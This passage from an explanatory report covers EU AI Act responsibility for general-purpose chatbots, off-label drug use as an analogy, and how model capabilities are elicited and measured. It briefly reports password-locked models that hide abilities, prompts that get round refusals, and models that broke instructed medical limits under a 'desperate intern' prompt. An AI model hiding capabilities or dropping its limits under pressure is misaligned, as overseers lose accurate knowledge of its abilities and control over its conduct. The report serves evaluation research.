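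The legal basis is less secure. Article 3(12) refers to a *specific* context of use set by the provider, while paragraph 12 infers a specific purpose when the provider has not specified one. It also treats foreseeable uses as part of the intended purpose, whereas Article 3(13) uses foreseeability to describe uses outside it. The two can be reconciled if a foreseeable use counts as intended unless the provider excludes it. Ranking job applicants is then an intended use of a chatbot sold without limits, and a foreseeable misuse of an identical chatbot whose provider consistently rules out use in hiring. This reading is coherent, and drug labels work in a similar way. But the Council proposed an explicit rule along these lines in 2022, and a company could argue in court that legislators considered the idea and left it out. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the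 EU can settle the point.

Even if paragraph 12 is kept, the result would be a list of uses the product isn't intended for. A developer could exclude all eight areas in Annex III, clearly and in every document, without saying what its chatbot does well.

### The reading in which the user fixes the purpose

The law firm DLA Piper, by contrast, argues that because users of a multi-purpose system choose what to do with it, they define its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense" and may take on the provider's obligations if the chosen use is high-risk.

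Taken literally, this conflicts with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention and doesn't mention the user's. The reading works only with Article 25, under which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become a provider (Springlex, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, an unofficial copy of the text). A deployer is a person or organisation using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use. One way to become a provider is to change the intended purpose of a system, expressly including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes the system high-risk. The user's purpose then counts because the user has become the provider.

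The change-of-purpose rule, however, applies only to a system that wasn't already high-risk. If paragraph 12 has made a chatbot high-risk from the day it went on sale, an employer who uses it for hiring hasn't changed its classification and so doesn't become a provider under this rule. The two readings give opposite answers for any chatbot sold without consistent limits. DLA Piper says the draft "largely" confirms that the organisation directing a high-risk use carries the burden, and treats paragraph 12 as an important nuance. For the products the firm was asked about, paragraph 12 looks more like a reversal, because it moves the provider's duties back to the developer.

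### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a wholesaler receives 300 applications for a warehouse manager job. An HR officer uploads the CVs to a general chatbot, asks it to rank the best 20, and reads only those.

This is a high-risk use on almost any reading of the draft. DLA Piper explains that the test is whether the system materially influences a decision about a person, and tools that filter, score or rank candidates typically do. The officer reviews the top 20 applications and nobody reviews the other 280, but the officer's review doesn't change the classification. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) explains that the Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and that this oversight has no effect on a system's intended purpose.

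Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list from high-risk classification, such as those intended for a narrow procedural task or for preparatory work. A tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's inputs qualifies, and one that puts CVs into a common format may too, but a tool that ranks candidates does not qualify. The exemption also never covers profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and ranking people by their CVs probably counts. An HR officer may use the same chatbot to write the job description and rank the candidates. Because the Act classifies systems, that chatbot needs a single classification even though one use is exempt and the other is high-risk.

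Who has the provider's duties depends on the reading, and on how the developer sells the chatbot.

| How the developer presents the chatbot | Provider under paragraph 12 | Provider if the user fixes the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements show it shortlisting candidates | Developer | Employer |
| "Ask it anything", with no consistent limits | Developer | Employer |
| Every document clearly rules out hiring | Employer | Employer |

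The first row is the easiest to decide. The legal definition of intended purpose includes uses specified in sales material, so shortlisting is an intended purpose if the developer advertises it, and paragraph 12 is right. The last row isn't in dispute. The draft is most open to challenge on the middle row, where the developer has promoted no particular use.

Neither the developer nor the wholesaler is well placed to do the provider's work in the middle row. A provider has to manage risks, write technical documentation, test accuracy and assess the system's conformity before using or selling it for the purpose. The developer knows the model but has never seen the wholesaler's vacancy, its applicants or the officer's prompt. Because a test result applies only to the configuration tested, the developer would have to prescribe a way of ranking applicants and test that, which would in effect mean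 making a recruitment product. The wholesaler can't inspect the training data or alter the model, although it knows the job.

Under Article 25, when responsibility passes to a new provider such as the wholesaler, the original provider generally has to cooperate and supply information and technical access. It does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In the last row of the table, the wholesaler therefore has all the duties of a provider but little right to the documents it would need to fulfil them. The sensible response is to stop using the chatbot to rank applicants, and legislators may have intended this.

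It's also unclear whether one officer's prompt counts as changing a system's intended purpose. If it does, a company could become a provider without any manager knowing.

A dedicated recruitment product removes some of this uncertainty. If a software firm builds a CV-ranking service on a general-purpose model, that firm has stated a purpose and is the provider. Article 25(4) sets out how suppliers of components and services to a high-risk system must cooperate with its provider. But *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. The software firm might switch models, or a recruitment agency might add its own scoring.

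The provider, whoever that is, has to choose what "accurate" means for a ranking. Agreement with experienced recruiters is easy to measure, but a chatbot could score well by copying their mistakes. Later performance in the job is closer to what the employer cares about, but the wholesaler will observe it only for the person it hires. The Act leaves this choice to the provider, as long as the accuracy is appropriate. It doesn't require a comparison with how well the HR officer would have done alone.

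### The record so far

No authority has yet enforced the high-risk duties, so any assessment of the EU's approach has to rely on drafts, guidance and disagreements between lawyers. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

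The Parliament's researchers give missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, which would be valuable when the rule only requires "appropriate" accuracy. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still under development. The Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

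The classification guidelines have also been late. They were originally due by 2 February 2026, and CADE Project's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* reported that the Commission then postponed them again, missing a second deadline. The consultation on the May draft ran until 23 July. In early September, the European Commission's AI Act help desk page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption, and there has been no sign of a final version since. The Commission did adopt its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in July.

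Guidelines on Article 25 are further behind. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to write them, and a footnote in the May draft confirms that they are in preparation. No draft appears to be public. Five years after the Council first discussed who should be responsible for a general-purpose system that someone puts to a regulated use, the people affected still have no authoritative guidance on which of two incompatible readings is correct.

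The delay may also exempt some products for a while. High-risk systems already on the market at a cut-off date (2 August 2026 in the May draft) come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A chatbot whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months probably wouldn't stay exempt for long, but someone would have to decide which replacement counted as a significant design change.

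The model track is further along. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties with fines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, namely how many there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. These questions are about harm, as one would expect from the duties. Uuk also describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results.

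So far, intended purpose has worked tolerably well for deciding who is responsible for a product with an obvious use, but not for chatbots, where it has led to a dispute about how to interpret advertisements. Regulating models separately was reasonable, since legislators would otherwise have had to invent a purpose for them or leave them unregulated. The drawback is that the rules for models don't cover performance, apart from the duty to report it. Paragraph 12 could still change how companies behave. The first sign would be developers removing recruitment from their marketing or publishing evidence that their chatbots do it well.

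### How other jurisdictions define general-purpose AI

Few other governments have tried to separate use from capability. Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in force, adopted or proposed by 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. None of the twenty hosts a developer of the most advanced models, so the United States and China are absent, and the researchers caution that the sample isn't representative.

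Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one definition of general-purpose AI or something close to it, while Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none. In fifteen of the seventeen, a product is covered if it matches a written description or produces a certain kind of content, such as text or images. Only the EU and South Korea also cover models based on their capabilities and let authorities designate particular models. South Korea is the only one whose definitions take account of how or where someone uses the model.

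Schwab and colleagues counted 52 of these definitions and found that just over two-thirds didn't mention the ability to do a variety of tasks. Eighteen define generative AI only by what it produces, which covers a program that can only write poems but might not cover one that plans, translates and controls machinery. The EU was the only jurisdiction whose definitions had all six features the researchers looked for, although they acknowledge that they based the list partly on the AI Act.

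Only the EU defines models and systems separately in binding law. This distinction decides whether a duty falls on the developer or on the employer with 300 CVs. Fifteen of the twenty binding instruments in the survey impose duties without defining general-purpose AI, while nearly half of the non-binding ones define it.

Schwab and colleagues found no binding requirement outside the EU for model developers to evaluate their models. Their survey covers rules about risk, so it can't show whether any government requires evidence that a model is useful.

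## Off-label use and what it shows about evidence

US law lets doctors prescribe drugs for purposes that no regulator has checked, and they do so every day. Similarly, an AI developer could prove that its model works for a few uses and leave people free to try it on everything else. Whether that would be reasonable depends on how off-label prescribing turns out for patients and on who limits it.

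### What counts as off-label

Off-label use means using an authorised product outside its authorised indication. FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, a page for patients, gives three examples: treating one cancer with a drug approved for another, giving a drug as a liquid when the approved form is a capsule, and taking two tablets a day instead of one. Giving a child a drug approved only for adults is also off-label. Strictly speaking, a product that the FDA has never authorised for any use has no off-label uses.

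Off-label use differs from abuse. Xyrem, the sedative at issue in *United States v. Caronia*, a 2012 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, has a history of both. The FDA approved it for two symptoms of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. A doctor who prescribes it for fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, is using it off-label. Its active ingredient, GHB, is also known as a date-rape drug, and slipping it into someone's drink is abuse because the purpose isn't treatment.

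Off-label use also differs from contraindicated use, in which the patient has a condition that makes the drug too risky. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) describes off-label use as lacking evidence of benefit and contraindicated use as having evidence of risk. A prescription can be both on-label and contraindicated if the drug is approved for one of the patient's illnesses but too risky because of another.

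| Kind of use | What defines it | Drug example | Closest chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-label | Authorised product, unauthorised use | Xyrem for fibromyalgia | None until a regulator authorises some use |
| Contraindicated | Known risk outweighs any benefit | Certain antipsychotics for patients with dementia | A task on which tests have found dangerous errors |
| Abuse | The aim is harmful or has nothing to do with treatment | GHB in a stranger's drink | Writing messages for a fraud |
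| Forbidden | A law or the provider's terms rule it out | Growth hormone outside its permitted uses | Anything the terms of service exclude |

The last row combines two different kinds of prohibition. Congress banned off-label use of growth hormone, whereas a chatbot's terms of service are a contract the company wrote and can change. Those terms show what the company will tolerate, which may have little to do with what its model does well. A company might forbid legal advice because it fears lawsuits, and allow tax questions it has never tested. The EU's category of reasonably foreseeable misuse differs from both, because it depends on what the provider intended and doesn't require an authorised product.

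### Why doctors have more freedom than makers

*Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for Congress, explains that the FDA regulates drugs and their makers while the states regulate doctors. Once a drug is on the market, a licensed doctor can prescribe it for almost anything. Doctors have the same freedom with medical devices. In 2001, the Supreme Court called off-label use of devices an "accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA's task of regulating them without directly interfering in the practice of medicine.

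There are good practical reasons for this freedom. A maker may see no profit in running trials for a rare disease, and a drug tested only on adults may be the best option for a sick child. Off-label use can also save money. Many eye doctors treat macular degeneration, which damages sight, with the cancer drug Avastin because Lucentis, the same maker's approved treatment, costs much more.

Doctors can face malpractice claims over off-label prescribing, and insurers can refuse to pay for it. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, can cover an off-label use if published clinical evidence or one of several recognised compendia (reference works that assess drug uses) supports it.

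Drug makers have less freedom to promote off-label uses than doctors have to prescribe them. In 2005, Alfred Caronia, a sales representative for Xyrem's maker, agreed with a doctor that the drug could be used for chronic pain and daytime fatigue. The doctor was cooperating with federal investigators, and the conversation was recorded. A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug, on the theory that Xyrem's label had no adequate directions for the uses he was promoting. The Second Circuit overturned the conviction two to one. The majority reasoned that if doctors may lawfully prescribe off-label, the government can't make it a crime for a company simply to tell them the truth about off-label uses. The government can still punish false or misleading promotion.

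The decision has limits. Days later, Bexis (2012) pointed out on the Drug and Device Law blog that one man had won an appeal and that the court had not barred the FDA or the Justice Department from doing anything. The ruling would probably do little to help a company that advertised an unauthorised chatbot for diagnosing disease. The judges distinguished Caronia's case from an earlier one in which another court had found that the Constitution did not protect claims about treating disease with a product that had no FDA approval at all.

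FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) describes how a firm can tell clinicians about an unapproved use without the agency treating that message alone as evidence of a new intended use. The firm should share only scientifically sound studies and say plainly that the FDA hasn't approved the use and that its safety and effectiveness haven't been established. It should also disclose serious risks and conflicting findings, and keep this information separate from its advertising, on its own web page if online. The law firm King & Spalding's summary, *FDA finalizes guidance on scientific information on unapproved uses*, notes that the 2023 draft would also have required the information to be clinically relevant. The FDA marked the January 2025 text "not for current implementation" while the Office of Management and Budget reviewed its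 paperwork requirements.

The guidance doesn't cover messages to patients, but it repeats the principle that proof for one use "provides no guarantee" for another. It gives the example of drugs that suppress minor irregular heartbeats. Doctors once widely believed that suppressing these beats after a heart attack would help patients live longer. When the National Institutes of Health tested the drugs in a controlled trial, they did suppress the irregular beats, but the patients taking them died at about two and a half times the rate of the others.

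### How much off-label use has good evidence

The best-known estimate of off-label use comes from Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*. They took nationally representative US data from 2001 on 160 common drugs and the diagnoses doctors used them for, and sorted each pairing of drug and diagnosis into three groups: approved by the FDA, off-label with strong scientific support, and off-label with little or none. Off-label use made up 21% of the total, and 73% of that off-label use had little or no support. About 15% of all use therefore had neither approval nor strong scientific support. They counted a use as supported if a standard compendium reported that the drug had worked in controlled trials or in clinical settings, which isn't an especially strict test.

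Drugs vary widely around the average. Gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, was used off-label 83% of the time. Among psychiatric drugs, only 4% of off-label use had strong support.

Later studies have produced very different estimates. Eguale and colleagues (2016) found that 12% of prescriptions in Canadian primary care were off-label, while a statistical model of visits to US doctors estimated 38%. Much of the uncertainty arises because US prescriptions don't have to state what the drug is for, so researchers usually have to infer it.

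Blankart and Lichtenberg show how much the estimated rate of off-label use depends on that inference. They matched 1.6 million US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 with the recorded illnesses of the 46,770 patients who received them. When they counted a prescription as on-label if the patient had any illness the drug was approved for, 25% of prescriptions were off-label. The figure rose to 44% when they considered only the illness linked to each prescription.

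Off-label use can be well supported, and in cancer care, labels often lag behind the evidence. Bodie describes a 2018 study of 43 cancer drugs, in which 56% of the uses accepted by a leading compendium were off-label, and the researchers judged 91% of those to be well accepted. These percentages count entries in the compendium, not prescriptions.

The study by Eguale and colleagues is the most useful for deciding what to worry about. Their database recorded the reason for every prescription and any adverse events, so they didn't have to guess which uses were off-label. Patients had more adverse events with off-label prescriptions overall. But Bodie reports that off-label uses with strong evidence had about the same rate as approved uses, and that the extra risk was concentrated in uses without strong evidence. On this measure, the strength of the evidence mattered more than the regulator's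 approval.

The study was observational, so some of the difference may reflect the patients. Doctors may turn to poorly supported treatments when the usual ones have failed, and those patients may already be sicker. A small Italian study, *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, found no overall link between off-label use and adverse reactions, which followed 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of on-label ones. However, children who took two or three off-label drugs at once had much higher odds of a reaction. Neither study measured whether the drugs worked, so a harmless but useless drug would do well in both.

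### Testing a few uses and leaving the rest free

Medicine accepts much untested use because forbidding it would deny some patients good treatment. By analogy, an AI developer could test its model thoroughly on summarising discharge letters, translating forms and writing code, and let users decide whether to use it for other tasks.

The analogy depends on the model having a tested core use, as every approved drug does. No medical regulator has yet accepted such a use for a general-purpose chatbot. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients in March 2026, but this status isn't an authorisation. A developer could still close this gap by voluntarily running good trials.

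It is harder to say what we would learn from those trials about other uses. When a drug maker tests one use, it learns about side effects, interactions and safe doses, and much of that still applies when a doctor prescribes the drug for something else. With a model, the main danger is usually a wrong answer, and how often it gives one depends on the task. A low error rate on discharge letters is little reason to trust the model's advice about chest pain, unless performance on one task predicts performance on the other.

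The proportions also differ. Radley and colleagues found that nearly four-fifths of drug use was on-label, but if a developer tested three uses of a chatbot, almost everything people did with it would fall outside those three. Gabapentin, which is mostly prescribed off-label, is a closer comparison than the average drug, though not a reassuring one.

### One model, three labels

Suppose people send a chatbot 1,000 requests. Twenty are for summaries of hospital discharge letters, the only use anyone has tested, and another 180 are other health requests. The developer is considering three labels.

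| Label | Requests outside the label | Requests for a tested use |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarising hospital discharge letters" | 98% | 2% |
| "Answering questions about health" | 80% | 2% |
| "Any task" | 0% | 2% |

The developer can eliminate off-label use by changing a few words on the label, without improving any answers or running any tests. The narrowest label looks worst in the middle column, but it is the only one that describes the evidence accurately.

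The FDA won't let drug makers write "any disease" on a label without evidence to match, so a drug's label is a rough guide to what somebody has tested. Some off-label cancer uses are well supported, but a doctor still learns something about the evidence from the fact that a use is off-label. Nobody checks a chatbot company's wording in the same way. For chatbots, the useful figure is the share of use that has good evidence behind it, regardless of how the company labels the product.

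### Keeping a model within its label

A developer could also write a label that states what the product is not for. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to help people with tasks such as understanding test results and preparing for appointments, and said that it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Martin and Peile argue that the FDA can disregard this disclaimer. People will predictably ask about a persistent cough or a strange mark on their skin, and they consider a product without safeguards against such questions to be designed to answer them.

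OpenAI could reply that knowing how customers use a product doesn't prove intent, but the FDA rule that protects firms on this point concerns clinicians' use of approved products. ChatGPT Health is not approved, and most of its users are not clinicians. The argument from design is still debatable, because a general ability to answer questions isn't the same as a feature built for diagnosis.

Meanwhile, warnings have largely disappeared from the answers themselves. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) tested successive language models on 500 medical questions and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Users who don't read the terms of service may therefore not learn which uses are excluded.

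Instructing the model to stay within its limits may not work either. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation, and that it must not give specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in an emergency. They then asked about preventive care and then about an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. They tested five medical settings, running each one five times.

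Both models kept to the rules in their final answers about preventive care. In the emergencies, GPT-4 always gave the kind of advice that would make it a medical device, and Llama-3 did so 52% of the time. Adding 48 examples from FDA guidance to the instructions did not change these overall rates. A further message, written as if from a desperate intern, also drew out such advice in many cases, but the models usually gave it without that message.

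Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with some of their own examples, such as Llama-3's suggestion of aspirin for an opioid overdose. Some other advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for trained clinicians. Both models are now well out of date, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably. But perfect compliance would not clearly be an improvement if it meant refusing to tell a bystander to call an ambulance.

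Weissman and colleagues describe answers beyond an approved indication as "off label". The comparison partly fits, but somebody has to decide to put a drug to a new use, whereas a model can move from a permitted topic to a forbidden one during a conversation without anyone deciding that it should. They suggest that regulators may need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support that isn't tied to specific indications, but acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to assess the effectiveness of such systems.

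### Who decides, and who finds out

Off-label prescribing also depends on the prescriber, who has medical training, can examine the patient and can lose a licence. This safeguard is imperfect. American Medical News (2009) reported a national survey in which doctors correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given condition only about half the time. Doctors who don't know that a use is off-label have no particular reason to look up the evidence for it, though they may still choose the right drug for the patient.

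Some chatbot users can play a similar role. A doctor can check a draft letter against the notes, and a programmer can run the code. A person who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms usually can't check the answer, and may have left out the most important detail. US law makes a drug prescription-only if people can't use it safely without supervision, but nobody sorts a chatbot's uses this way, so all of them are available without supervision. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) explores a proposal to license the AI itself, much as states license doctors.

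The remaining safeguard is that somebody notices when a use goes badly. The review *Off-Label Medication* lists several ways to monitor off-label drugs, including reports of side effects, patient registries and observational studies. These systems miss a lot. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* examined 20,854 German reports from 2000 to 2019 and found that only 3.5% were explicitly marked as off-label. The true share is probably higher, because doctors often give children drugs that makers have tested only on adults.

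There may be better records of how people use chatbots than of how they use drugs, but worse records of the resulting harm. A company that stores conversations has the user's request in the user's own words, which is more than an American pharmacy usually knows about a prescription. But the company seldom learns what happened next. Someone who decides not to see a doctor after a reassuring answer may never connect a late diagnosis with the chatbot. Makers of regulated medical devices have to report adverse events to the FDA, but makers of chatbots that aren't legally devices don't have that duty. The worst cases sometimes become public. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) cites documented harms, including suicides, in connection with the use of language models for mental health. Such cases show that harm occurs, but not how often, or whether people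 would have done better without the model.

Developers could fix part of this by asking a sample of consenting users what they did with the answer, but they would need a reason to do so. Bodie notes that drug makers rarely run trials of a well-established off-label use, since they are already making the sales and a trial might go badly. An AI developer that had tested three uses and could sell its model for all the others would have the same reasons not to test the rest. Medicare's compendium rule gives drug makers some incentive to produce evidence, because payment can depend on it. A hospital or school system could apply a similar rule to AI, paying only for uses supported by published evidence.

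## Capability and how it is elicited

A hospital that paid only for uses supported by published evidence would find plenty of evidence, but much of it would be about capability. A model's *capability* is what it can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. Test answers don't always show capability, because a model can get a question right by luck or wrong because the question was badly written.

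### What it means to say a model "can"

Philosophers have long analysed a person's ability to do something, such as swim, as meaning that they would succeed if they tried. With some adjustment, the same analysis applies to models. A model can do a task if there are conditions, such as a certain prompt, tools and settings, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Here, "tries" means only that the output is best explained as an attempt at that task, and implies no intention.

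Suppose a pharmacist asks a model whether each of 20 pairs of drugs interacts dangerously, and it correctly answers "yes" every time. The model may simply answer "yes" to everything. To check, the pharmacist can replace one drug in a pair with one that is safe to combine with the other, which should change the answer, and reword the question without changing the drugs, which should not. If the answer stays "yes" after the replacement, the 20 correct answers are no evidence that the model can detect interactions. New questions also help show whether a model memorised a test's answers during training.

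Saying that a model can "reliably" do a task requires specifying how often it must succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a given computing budget. Below a tiny threshold, the task is practically impossible for the model. Above a second, higher threshold, the model has a stable ability rather than a run of lucky guesses. The right second threshold depends on the task. Succeeding once in 100 attempts would be alarming if the task were to produce a working design for a weapon, but useless if it were to spot a drug interaction.

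The conditional also separates capability from *performance*, how often the model succeeds in a particular configuration, and from *tendency*, how often it attempts the task. Suppose nurses ask a model 100 questions about doses. It declines 40 and answers 57 of the other 60 correctly. It attempts 60% of the questions and succeeds in 95% of those attempts, so its performance is 57%. Safety training often works by reducing the tendency, so that the model refuses requests it could still fulfil. This is why a cleverly worded prompt can sometimes get round the refusal.

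The nurses get correct answers to 57% of the questions. The 95% may be too high even as a measure of capability, because the model could have declined the 40 hardest questions.

### Bringing a capability out

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, computing effort or further training that an evaluator uses to bring out a capability in a test. Suppose the task is to find mistakes in the medicines listed in discharge letters. An evaluator might proceed like this:

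1. Write a prompt that explains what counts as a mistake and how to set out the answer.
2. Add a few letters with the mistakes already marked. These examples mainly make it clear which task the evaluator wants done.
3. Connect tools, such as a drug database, through a program that lets the model look something up, read the result and then take another step. Researchers call such a program scaffolding.
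4. Allow more computing effort, so that the model can work through the letter at length before answering. Evaluators usually measure this effort in tokens, which are the words or parts of words that the model reads and writes.
5. Run the model several times on each letter and choose the best answer.
6. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on letters like these.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), an early survey of methods for improving a trained model, measured their benefits as "compute-equivalent gain", the extra training computation that would have improved the model by the same amount. The benefit of changing a prompt can then be compared with that of training a bigger model, which is much more expensive.

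The first five steps don't change the model's parameters, but fine-tuning does. If a model does well after an evaluator trains it on thousands of corrected letters, it may have learned the skill from those letters. Researchers have investigated this by training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, then trying to restore the hidden ability without the password. A modest amount of fine-tuning has often been enough, which suggests that fine-tuning can reveal an ability that ordinary prompts miss.

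Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, withheld the correct answers to reduce the risk of teaching the model the skill. They had a model label examples itself, for instance by judging whether a solution to a maths problem was right. A search procedure favoured sets of labels that were logically consistent and in which the model could predict each label from the others. They then fine-tuned the model on its own labels. With prompting alone, Meta's Llama 3 models, before any chat training, often did no better than guessing on three tests. After fine-tuning, they matched models trained on the correct answers in tests of maths and common misconceptions.

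The researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, and the method failed on it. The model had no information about this preference, and its choices were no better than chance. A hospital's house rules for discharge letters are similar in that somebody has to give them to the model.

### How much the results depend on it

In an early test, METR (2024), which evaluates AI models, ran several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 as agents (models that can act repeatedly, for example by running commands) on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as fixing a server. The version OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions succeeded 5% of the time, and the version released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had a second model choose among eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

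Most of the improvement therefore came from OpenAI's own training, which every customer received. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% is probably an underestimate. Two publicly available agent programs also did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, which shows how easily poor software can hide a model's ability.

More recent work has focused on how much computing a model can use during a test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

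| Benchmark | Usual budget, at most (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
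| HealthBench (health conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain because their margins of error or spread are almost as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because evaluators already allow millions of tokens for those tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

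That explanation doesn't fit HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual budget even though it is tiny. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. The models had no tools in the HealthBench test, so the test doesn't show whether looking things up would have improved their advice.

Security tasks are at the other extreme. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For the leading models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026. But the increase is consistent with AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*,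 which found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

AISI concludes that evaluators should report capability as a curve showing success at each budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound. However, a model that runs out of tokens would not necessarily do better with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the security tasks it failed, but a much larger budget brought almost no further successes.

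A model may often fail a task that is within its reach. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. That rules out a single lucky success, but few hospitals would accept a medicines check that worked two times in five. Newer models solved the tasks within their reach more consistently than older models did on every benchmark in this analysis except HealthBench.

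### Whether studies report their elicitation

Readers can allow for elicitation only if a study describes it. In their audit *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked whether academic papers do. They searched a research database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. A language model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 that tested named models on applied tasks, such as medical or legal ones. The researchers could retrieve readable full texts for 4,766 and coded a smaller sample by hand to check the automated readings.

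In the median paper, the strongest model tested scored 10.45 points below the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test, on an index that combines many benchmarks. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

The size of this gap depends heavily on an assumption about dates. Only 18.4% of the full texts said when testing took place, so the researchers assumed that most of the others tested 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, which still puts the typical paper behind the best available model, but by much less.

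The figures on reporting don't rely on that assumption. Some models have an optional reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. Among papers that tested such models, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether this mode was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% of full texts disclosed tool use. Descriptions of prompting were much more common, at 71.9%. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied. About half of all abstracts still drew conclusions about AI in general.

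The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it would achieve with better elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor define a related "publication elicitation gap" between the systems a paper tested and the ones a reader today would take it to be about. To illustrate how the differences might add up, they reduce a coding score from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps. Six of the steps are interpolated estimates and the other three also switch to an older model, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of elicitation. Their audit found no sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones.

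If most patients use a free chatbot on its default settings, a health service needs a study of that chatbot. The gap between it and the best model is the wrong measure of effectiveness. Researchers must still report which version they tested and how they tested it.

### Ten attempts

Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of single attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is about 97%. An evaluator could truthfully report a success rate of 30% or 97%, depending on whether the model is allowed one attempt or ten.

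Independence matters a lot here. An average of 30% could also mean that the model succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. With ten attempts per task, it would then solve almost all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of all tasks.

Even when the attempts are independent, a user with ten answers has to choose one. A programmer with a good automatic test can check all ten and keep one that passes. But a patient who can't tell which answers are right is no better off than with a single answer, because on average three of the ten are right, so whichever one the patient picks has the same 30% chance of being right.

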